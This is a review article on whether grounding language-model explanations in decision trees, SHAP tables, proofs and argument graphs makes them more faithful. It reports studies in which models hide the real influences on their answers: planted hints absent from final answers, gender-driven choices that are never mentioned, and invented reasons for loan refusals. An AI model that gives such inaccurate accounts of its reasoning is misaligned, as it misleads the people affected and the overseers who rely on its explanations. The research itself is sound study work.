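# Grounding language-model explanations in symbolic structures: does it make them more faithful?

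## What makes an explanation faithful, grounded or hallucinated?

An explanation, or justification, is text that gives a reader the reasons for a decision, prediction or judgement. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, write explanations quickly and fluently. They are just as fluent when they invent facts or give a reason that played no part in the decision. One remedy is to first give the model a symbolic structure, which is an explicit, machine-readable representation that comes between the source material and the text, such as a set of rules, a table, a proof or a graph. The model then only has to verbalise the structure, which means turning it into ordinary language. Grounding means making the text depend on the structure, so that a reader can trace each statement back to it.

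Suppose a bank decides on small loans with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree tests whether the applicant's yearly income is below €30,000 and, if so, whether their debts exceed €10,000. If both answers are yes, the bank refuses the loan; otherwise, it grants it. One applicant earns €27,000 and owes €14,000, so the bank refuses. The tests that lead from the root of the tree to this output form the decision path. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that the features on the path account for the single decision even when the tree is too large to take in whole. The bank then has a language model write the letter, which reads, "Unfortunately, your credit history is too short for us to offer you this loan." The explanation is polite and believable, and the applicant's credit history is in fact short, at two years, but the tree contains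 no test of credit history.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found this kind of mistake in model-written accounts of unfavourable decisions and identified two mechanisms behind it. Sometimes the model's prior expectations overrode the data in the prompt, and sometimes the model made up a reason when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the bad outcome. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, told employees who did have outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". More expensive models made fewer such errors.

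### One word, three relations

The bank's letter is plainly unfaithful, but unfaithful to what? Researchers use the word for at least three relations.

Text faithfulness means that the text matches the structure, without additions or distortions. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) have language models write narratives from SHAP tables, and they call a narrative faithful if it agrees with the table. SHAP, the best-known method of feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. Following earlier work, He and Martens assume that the table is itself faithful to the predictive model. This is an assumption about structure fidelity, a separate relation which means that the structure correctly represents the facts or the system being explained.

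In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation has this process faithfulness if it gives the factors that actually produced the decision. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the term in the same way.

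Small changes to the loan case pull the relations apart.

| What happened at the bank | Reason in the letter | Text faithfulness | Structure fidelity | Process faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree produced the refusal from correct data | Short credit history | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| The tree produced the refusal from correct data | Income of €27,000, debts of €16,000 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
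| A clerk typed €14,000 for debts of €4,000, and the tree used that figure | Income of €27,000, debts of €14,000 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| An officer refused because of the applicant's address; the tree, run afterwards on correct data, gave the same result | Income of €27,000, debts of €14,000 | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The misquoted debt is the mildest failure, since the letter still gives the two factors that decided the outcome. He and Martens show a real narrative with the same type of error, in which a value of 4 in the SHAP table became a 5 in the text. The narrative also reversed the direction of one feature's influence and swapped the order of importance of two others. Those errors are worse because they change the account of the decision.

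The clerk's error is harder to spot because the letter and the path agree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar, real problem with COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have sometimes determined bail decisions. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An explanation that accurately reports the wrong figure is still valuable because it gives the applicant a chance to notice the mistake.

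The officer's refusal shows why a correct structure and a matching text may still not be enough. US credit rules cover a similar case, in which a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, if an application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the reasons in the refusal notice must relate to what that person reviewed.

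This gap can also arise without a human officer. Suppose the bank replaces its tree with an opaque model and explains that model with a surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to imitate it. A surrogate's fidelity is usually measured by how often its outputs agree with the original's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect agreement can mislead. Their construction takes two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The opaque model outputs 1 exactly when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 exactly when x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always agree, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100%, yet it doesn't use x₂ at all. If x₁ is income and x₂ is postcode, the surrogate attributes the bank's decisions to income when the model decides by postcode. Such a surrogate doesn't, in a strict sense, represent the system, but measuring output agreement cannot detect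 this.

An explanation can also include a feature that the model does not use. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica built a linear imitation of COMPAS that depended on race, then wrongly concluded that COMPAS did too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not.

Process faithfulness is hardest to establish when the language model makes the decision itself, because there is no decision path to look up. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites the argument that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no access to information about how the prediction arose. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and Sun calls the faithfulness of such explanations an open validation problem, since results vary with the task, the model and the test. Many tests rest on what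 Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The x₁ and x₂ example counts against this assumption, at least on the data where the features coincide. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that the assumption is difficult to apply to language models because the same model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs.

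*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical definition, counting an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The credit-history letter does badly on this test, because a reader would expect the same applicant to succeed with a longer history, but the tree would refuse them again. The result for the postcode surrogate depends heavily on which related inputs are chosen. It would pass while postcode and income moved together, but fail for an applicant who moved house without a change in pay.

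### Hallucinated, unsupported and true

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, which can be a data table as well as a document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "your debts are within our limit" would. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as "your credit history is short" when the source is the decision path.

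Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article about a London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct but could not have come from the article. But over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in the summarisers they tested were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found by contrast that much hallucinated content agreed with world knowledge. Neither result transfers to current models, though the share of true additions has plausibly risen, since Maynez and colleagues found it was highest in models with broad pretraining.

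The sentence in the bank's letter claims both that the credit history is short and that this is why the bank refused. The first claim is true but unsupported. The second contradicts the path if we treat the path as a complete account of the decision, since that rules out any further reason. Otherwise, it only lacks support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every verdict of hallucination involves a choice like this. An evaluator has to specify a reference (a document, a database, a program) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. These determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown, and the text counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false.

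*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for detecting hallucinations, uses a stricter standard. A claim is faithful to a document if an ordinary reader, going by what the document says, would agree that the claim is true. It is hallucinated if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it. If "your credit history is short" is checked against the decision path alone, it is therefore a hallucination under this standard, whereas Liu and colleagues would call it unknown. The stricter standard seems right for a refusal letter, because a reader will take anything in the letter as a reason for the refusal. Because definitions differ, a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used, but the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021 (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026).

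In the opposite case, the text is correct by luck. Low income and high debt are a sensible guess for almost any refused loan, so a model that was never given the path could still write an accurate letter, one that matches the structure without being grounded in it. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a procedural hallucination, meaning that every statement is true but the model had no proper basis for it.

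One can tell the two apart by changing the structure and checking whether the text changes too. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, did this with 30 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation was based on the SHAP values and decision paths of the trained predictor, and the other on those of a randomly initialised one. Both used the same prompt template. The paired explanations agreed very little, so the language model was not simply repeating general chemistry. The paper concludes that the text is strictly faithful to the evidence, but this goes too far, because a model can react to every change in a table and still misread the table each time.

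### Why a convincing explanation can be the worst kind

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating it from faithfulness to the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome, because an obviously poor explanation would at least have put the judge on guard.

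Lakkaraju and Bastani measured how large this effect can be. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three sets of rules that imitated it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% trusted it. One imitation matched the model's outputs 98.2% of the time but used previous jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. Of the students who saw it, 88% trusted the model. Another imitation kept race and gender and matched the model slightly more often, and 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. Each group had only about ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. The study did not involve a language model, but fluent prose would presumably not have made the students more suspicious.

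A loan applicant who believes the letter may appeal over their credit history, perhaps with records from an older account abroad, and the appeal will fail however good the records are. Or they may wait three years for the history to lengthen, apply again and get another refusal, when paying off €4,000 of debt would have been enough.

The CFPB commentary addresses this problem by requiring a lender's stated reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored", even if an applicant may not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. Process faithfulness therefore takes priority over plausibility when the two conflict. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), reports a judgment on an Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The person affected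 must be able to understand and challenge the decision, so the explanation has to describe the procedure "actually applied". Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so verbalisation has an obvious use here.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, since they wouldn't need the explanation if they understood the model. This is persuasive for process faithfulness, but it doesn't apply to text faithfulness, where a person can compare the letter with the decision path line by line.

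### What a supplied structure can secure

Text faithfulness is thus the relation that a supplied structure can secure directly. Some steps of the comparison can be automated. In He and Martens's system, a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The program reports any mismatch so that another model can revise the text. The extraction can go wrong, but it has a definite correct answer.

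Structure fidelity needs evidence from outside the text. Someone has to check the applicant's debts against the bank's records, or the surrogate against the opaque model. Process faithfulness needs an argument that the structure produced the decision. This is easy to show for the bank's tree, because the path it followed is the computation. For that reason, Rudin argues that readable models of this kind should make high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about models that their designers call inherently interpretable, and want that claim tested like any other. With a surrogate or a table of attributions, the argument has to show that something that imitates the decision also reflects how it was made. However well written, the letter can't provide this argument or the evidence for structure fidelity.

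## How often do models explain themselves unfaithfully when given no structure?

Grounding is worth the effort only if models explain themselves unfaithfully without it. The baseline is a self-explanation, in which a model justifies its own answer with no decision path or table to work from. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

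### How an intervention test works

The nurse experiment is an intervention test. The tester changes one factor in the input, sees whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, was being helpful or trying to take credit. Suppose a model answers "being helpful", but switches to "trying to take credit" when the tester inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Since only that word changed, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

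An explanation passes if it mentions a factor that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. Some tests use only cases where the answer changed, so a model could pass them by mentioning every factor. Cheah and colleagues instead measure the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3 8B (2025), scored close to 0.

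In 2023, Turpin and colleagues were among the first to document unfaithful explanations from language models. They planted a bias in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples whose answer was always (A) (described in Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*). The bias changed the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it.

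### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentioned

Inserting a single word is a crude test, because explanations usually cite broader factors, such as a patient's medical history, which Matton and colleagues call concepts. They had a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them removed or replaced. They asked the tested model each version 50 times, since its answers vary between runs, and calculated two numbers for each concept.

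One is the causal effect, which measures how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes. It averages D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)] over the altered versions, where P gives the probability of each answer y after the change and Q the probability before it. If the distribution stays the same, the effect is 0. With natural logarithms, a switch from an 80–20 split between two answers to a 20–80 split has an effect of about 0.83. The other is the mention rate, the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. GPT-4o makes that judgement too.

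The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the effects and the mention rates. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues estimate the scores jointly, which pulls each score towards the others in the dataset. A negative score means the explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often than influential ones, though every statement in them may still be true.

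One medical question describes a confused 38-year-old man with a body temperature of 32°C. His father found the apartment "pretty cold" because the windows had been open all night. The man takes medication for several conditions and started a new drug ten days ago. The model has to pick the drug that most likely caused his state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored −0.29 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.15. These scores can be explained by looking at six of the nine concepts.

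| Information in the question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mention rate | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold apartment | 1.32 | 16% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Medical history | 0.38 | 64% | 0.01 | 64% |
| New drug ten days ago | 0.11 | 100% | 0.02 | 74% |
| Vital signs | 0.11 | 100% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Physical examination | 0.05 | 100% | 0.16 | 40% |
| Age | 0.03 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

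A doctor reading Claude's explanations would conclude that the physical examination was decisive and the cold apartment hardly mattered, when the reverse was true. For GPT-3.5, the examination mattered most, but its explanations usually left it out.

These scores are fragile, though. The plain correlation for Claude across all nine concepts is about −0.34, but it would be about +0.16 without the cold apartment, so the negative sign comes from one very large omission. The 90% intervals, −0.82 to 0.17 for Claude and −0.33 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, overlap too much to rank the two models. GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.29, but no concept had an effect above 0.06 on its answers, so its score correlates mention rates with near-zero effects. The method can also underestimate a concept's effect when the rest of the question implies that concept. For example, deleting the statement that the man came in with an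 altered mental state does little if the text still describes his confusion.

Over 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, the scores were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. Surprisingly, the oldest model scored highest both times, though the intervals again overlap. This may be partly because the newer models have learned to avoid sensitive judgements without mentioning this in their explanations. Asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent", GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and gave the story's ambiguity as the reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes, the story was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked one of the men.

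All three models scored 0.95 on the five bias questions that had a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car. Unfaithful explanations therefore seem to occur mostly when the text doesn't settle the answer, which is also when a reader most needs the explanation. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes did not help. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude barely changed, and GPT-3.5's fell to 0.61.

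### Reasoning models and planted hints

All of these are older models. Reasoning models, trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer, might do better because the trace comes before the decision. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, most from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

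It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Young cites lower figures from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025), 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, so progress between models can't explain the gap. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the served model may have changed.

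The choice of judge matters even when the traces are identical. Young also ran a pipeline that searched each trace for telltale phrases, such as "professor", and sent only the traces without a match to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
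| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows the difference best. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, which satisfied the phrase search, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not find that the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4's stricter check is closer to process faithfulness, since a model can mention an opinion and still present its conclusion as independent of it.

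Most users read the final answer, not the trace. By a rough keyword count, the traces in Young's experiment referred to the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) made the same comparison for 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. The hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in another 11.8%, so about two-thirds of the answers left it out. Young interprets the gap between traces and answers as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to explain their choice. Leaving the hint out of a short reply therefore isn't necessarily suppression, though the reply is still a poor explanation if someone uses it as one.

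### Do self-explanations help predict behaviour?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests measure a disappearing weakness, because stronger models increasingly ignore planted cues, and that inserting random words can make questions unnatural. It instead uses pairs of real cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two details. A second model sees the first model's answer for one patient and predicts its answer for the other, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is one third, because the explanations removed a third of the errors.

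For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, which is a good reason not to dismiss self-explanations altogether. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictor models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

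Part of the benefit has little to do with self-knowledge. When a model's explanation was replaced with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a starting range of 30% to 36%. The drop was consistent across five model families, so models do seem to have some privileged information about themselves, but the other model's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

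### Consistency or the inner process?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these input-output tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computation that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the answer. They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and got conflicting results.

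If consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, a failed test should be more informative than a passed one. But a failure can have causes other than unfaithfulness. An inserted word may draw the model's attention to a different part of the question, which then becomes the true reason for its answer. A program that searches for the word may miss a paraphrase. *From Plausible to Actionable* also warns against relying on a single run. These problems don't explain GPT-3.5's result in the nurse experiment, where the preference reversed over 100 runs and the model never mentioned gender.

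Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, answer the objection by looking inside the model. One of their tasks asks for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman. They use a decoding method to turn the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computed while processing the question, into words. They count an explanation as faithful if the name it gives for the intermediate step can be decoded from at least one relevant hidden state. Among correct answers, 48.4% of explanations from the smallest Gemma 2 model (2024) were faithful by this test, compared with 68.8% from the largest and 51.1% from Mistral 7B (2024).

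This is closer to the inner process, but finding a name in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model used it. Bhan and colleagues run a stronger test on classification tasks by erasing a concept from the hidden states and measuring whether the model's confidence in its answer changes. For correct answers, 53.0% to 96.0% of the cited concepts mattered, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tried to make explanations more faithful by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the hidden states while the model writes. The pattern came from the average difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations. On the two-step questions, steering turned 8.7% to 11.1% of the Gemma models' unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. These figures don't subtract any faithful explanations that steering made unfaithful. Suppressing a pattern associated with hallucination worked almost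 as well.

Training had a larger effect in Cheah and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded their two small models for mentioning a factor when, and only when, it had changed the answer. Scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 when the factor was someone's opinion about the answer, and to 0.536 when it was a random word. The improvement carried over to new datasets but barely to the other kind of factor. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the reward was based on which factors had influenced the models before training, and their decisions may have shifted to match.

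Another reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is to evaluate the faithfulness metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models so that the researchers know which of two explanations is more faithful, then counts how often a metric prefers it. Such checks are needed because Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, still found substantial disagreement between metrics. An unfaithfulness rate from one test therefore can't serve as the baseline for a grounded system scored with another. To find out what a symbolic structure adds, researchers have to apply the same test to the same model with and without it.

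## How is a structure built, checked and put into words?

Researchers need a system that supplies a structure before they can compare explanations with and without one. The bank's loan decision illustrates the common pipeline.

A program runs the decision tree on the application and records every test it applies. It then checks the record. Each test has to refer to a field on the application form, the figures have to match the form, and repeating the tests has to give the same decision. Next, the program serialises the path, which means writing it out as text. Many systems use JSON, a standard format for labelled values:

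```json
{
  "decision": "refuse",
  "path": [
    {"feature": "yearly_income_eur", "value": 27000, "test": "below 30000", "result": "yes"},
    {"feature": "debts_eur", "value": 14000, "test": "above 10000", "result": "yes"}
  ]
}
```

The prompt combines this record with an instruction to explain the decision using only the listed tests, copy the figures exactly and add no other reasons. The language model writes the letter, and a program or a person compares it with the record. A good sentence would be:

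> We refused the loan because your yearly income of €27,000 is below €30,000 and your debts of €14,000 are above €10,000.

A bad one can look almost identical:

> Your yearly income of €27,000 is below our €30,000 minimum, and your debts of €14,000 are also above our €10,000 limit.

The bad sentence turns one joint condition into two separate ones, so the applicant may think they have to earn more as well as owe less. The bank has no minimum income, and its tree would grant the loan to someone who earns €27,000 and owes €8,000. A program that compares only features and numbers would miss this error, because all the figures are right and there is no invented credit history.

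The path doesn't contradict this mistake, because it shows only the branches that the tree followed. A letter that tells the applicant what to change must draw on more of the tree. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that converts a tree into linear constraints, one set for each path, so that a user can leave some of a case's values unspecified. With income fixed at €27,000 and debts unspecified, such a tool would show that the bank refuses the loan if debts exceed €10,000 and otherwise grants it.

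More structure isn't always better. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2026) gave two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral 3.2 24B, either a full proof or only the premises it started from. Seven experts compared the short messages the models wrote. For warnings to drone pilots, they preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of cases. For biology lessons, they preferred it in only 17.5% of cases and the one based on the premises in 45%. The full proofs led the models to use more general wording. This helped when a pilot needed to hear "risk of crash" rather than map coordinates, but the models also replaced the name of a specific cancer with "cancer".

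### Where the structure comes from

The loan path is the simplest case because the program that made the decision also recorded it. Even then, the raw record may be unreadable. In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles*, Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues (2025) used a solver for a number puzzle in which the player shades some of the squares in a grid. For one 25-square puzzle, the solver's proof that the solution is unique ran to 82,438 characters. The researchers replaced it with separate proofs for individual squares, ordered so that each could build on earlier ones. These proofs averaged 159 characters, and the researchers used pictures for five squares that were hard to explain in logic.

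However, the system generates the short proofs after it knows the solution, so they show why the answer is right, not how the solver found it. This is harmless in a puzzle, but if a bank reconstructed its reasons for a refusal this way, the explanation would no longer be tied to the process that produced the decision.

If the deciding model is opaque, the bank can train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, and read the path from that. It's hard to make a surrogate both simple enough to read and complex enough to match the original. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried to reproduce the scores that a neural network gave to student essays. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, left between 5% and 19% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Small linear formulas did worse, but a random forest is too large to read as a set of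 rules.

Fidelity also has to be measured on new cases. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that a decision tree can match any model perfectly on a given dataset by overfitting, and still disagree with it elsewhere. Some opaque models can be converted exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method that turns a random forest into a single tree with the same output for every possible input, though that tree may still be too large to explain in a letter. If the bank already has a small tree, checking whether it is equivalent to the forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases.

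A language model can also extract the structure from documents. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn a collection of documents into a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, each linked to its source. In one scenario, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. Sixteen pieces of evidence support the claim and four oppose it, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. The system adds the assumption that results in mice carry over to patients, which no paper in the collection states, and marks it as inferred.

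Such marks and links make an extracted graph easier to check, but it can still be wrong. A model can link a sentence to the correct passage and still record an objection as support. Vink and colleagues warn that an explicit argument is not necessarily correct. Systems that translate text into formal logic have the same problem.

### What "verified" can mean

A developer who calls a structure "verified" may mean only that it is well formed, with every part in its place. They may instead mean that it is consistent or true to its source. The requirements for each depend on where the structure came from.

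| Origin of the structure | Well formed | Consistent | True to its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tree | Every test names a field on the form | Repeating the tests gives the same decision | The program logged the path as it ran, and the figures match the bank's records |
| A surrogate | Every test names a field on the form | Repeating the tests gives the surrogate's output | The surrogate matches the opaque model on new cases and uses the same features |
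| A graph extracted from documents | No duplicate identifiers or links to missing statements | The main claim survives the objections in the graph | The documents make these claims and connect them in this way |

Ordinary programs and solvers can do the checks in the two middle columns. The check in the last column needs outside evidence, because the path is still well formed and consistent despite the clerk's typing error.

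"True to its source" is also ambiguous until someone names the source. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained simple surrogates to imitate neural networks. Some matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had missed whatever made the network better than simple models. For a refusal letter, the relevant source is the bank's model, even if it predicts repayment poorly. An economist who wants to know why borrowers default would need to check the explanation against real outcomes instead.

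### Exact checks against a language-model reviewer

Developers often ask a second language model to review a structure, even for faults that an ordinary program could find. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this practice in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They took 112 short texts with hand-drawn argument graphs and made damaged copies of the graphs with one defect each. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed every graph three times.

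| Defect | Damaged graphs | Found in at least one run | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items share an identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to a missing item | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Statements support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The exact checker found all 404 defects, as expected, because Bąba and Chudziak designed it to detect these defects and kept only damaged graphs on which it reported the intended defect. The reviewer's recall, the share of defects it found, was close to perfect.

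The difference showed on the 112 undamaged graphs, where the reviewer objected to 11, or 9.8%. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 6.2% when it was given the same graph three times. It had particular trouble with exceptions, statements that block an argument, and sometimes treated them as support even though the prompt explained the convention. A review typically took 2.8 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the exact check.

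A false-alarm rate of 9.8% matters more when most graphs are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graphs are defective. At the rates in this study, the reviewer would flag about 98 of them and about 88 of the 900 correct ones, so almost half of the flagged graphs would be correct. If another model then tries to repair the flagged graphs, it may damage the correct ones.

The graphs were small, with three to ten nodes each, and the study used only one reviewer model. Of the reviewer's 261 raw objections, 218 concerned labels for the type of argument, which Bąba and Chudziak had assigned mechanically. They left these objections out of the error count because the objections were largely correct. This is some evidence in the reviewer's favour, since the exact checker could not detect that a permitted label was a poor fit.

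An exact checker also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written down. When Gemini generated graphs itself, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of allowed values. But the type of argument was a free-text field, and Gemini gave it invalid labels in 24 of 112 graphs. The checker would have caught all of these if that field had also had a fixed list.

Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact checks should come first and that language models should judge only what no exact method can decide, such as whether the graph matches the text. This seems sensible, but they did not measure how well the reviewer makes these harder judgments. All four defects they injected concern form, so the study provides little evidence about whether a graph that passes is true to its source.

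### Templates or free rewriting?

A template can put a checked structure into words by fixed rules, without a language model, as Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) show in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*. They use s(CASP), which runs logic programs by working backwards from a question to the rules and facts that answer it. These steps form a proof tree. In one example, Bob either goes to the opera or stays at home, and he always stays at home on Mondays. If a user asks when Bob goes to the opera, the answer is any day except Monday.

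The built-in templates translate the proof tree symbol by symbol. The sign between a conclusion and its conditions becomes "because", a comma becomes "and", and "not" becomes "there is no evidence that". The explanation begins "'opera' holds (for A), with A not equal monday". A programmer can add better wording for each kind of statement, which changes this line to "Bob goes to the opera on a day A not equal monday".

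Each line of the text corresponds to a step in the proof, so a template can't add a credit history that the proof doesn't contain. It can still mislead, because a person writes its wording. The built-in template says there is no evidence that Bob stays at home, while the custom one says he "does not stay at home", which is a stronger claim. Arias and colleagues also applied their system to a program that recommends treatments for heart failure, where the text says there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant. If a programmer shortened this to "the patient is not pregnant", a doctor might not realise that nobody had asked. The error would recur in every explanation that used the template, but correcting the template would fix them all.

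The proof trees leave out some reasons by design. In an eye-treatment example, a patient called Peter can't have laser surgery because he is short of money and because he is due to have corrective lenses. Either reason is enough for a proof, so the tree gives only the first. If a refusal letter did the same, an applicant could fix the stated problem and then be refused again for another.

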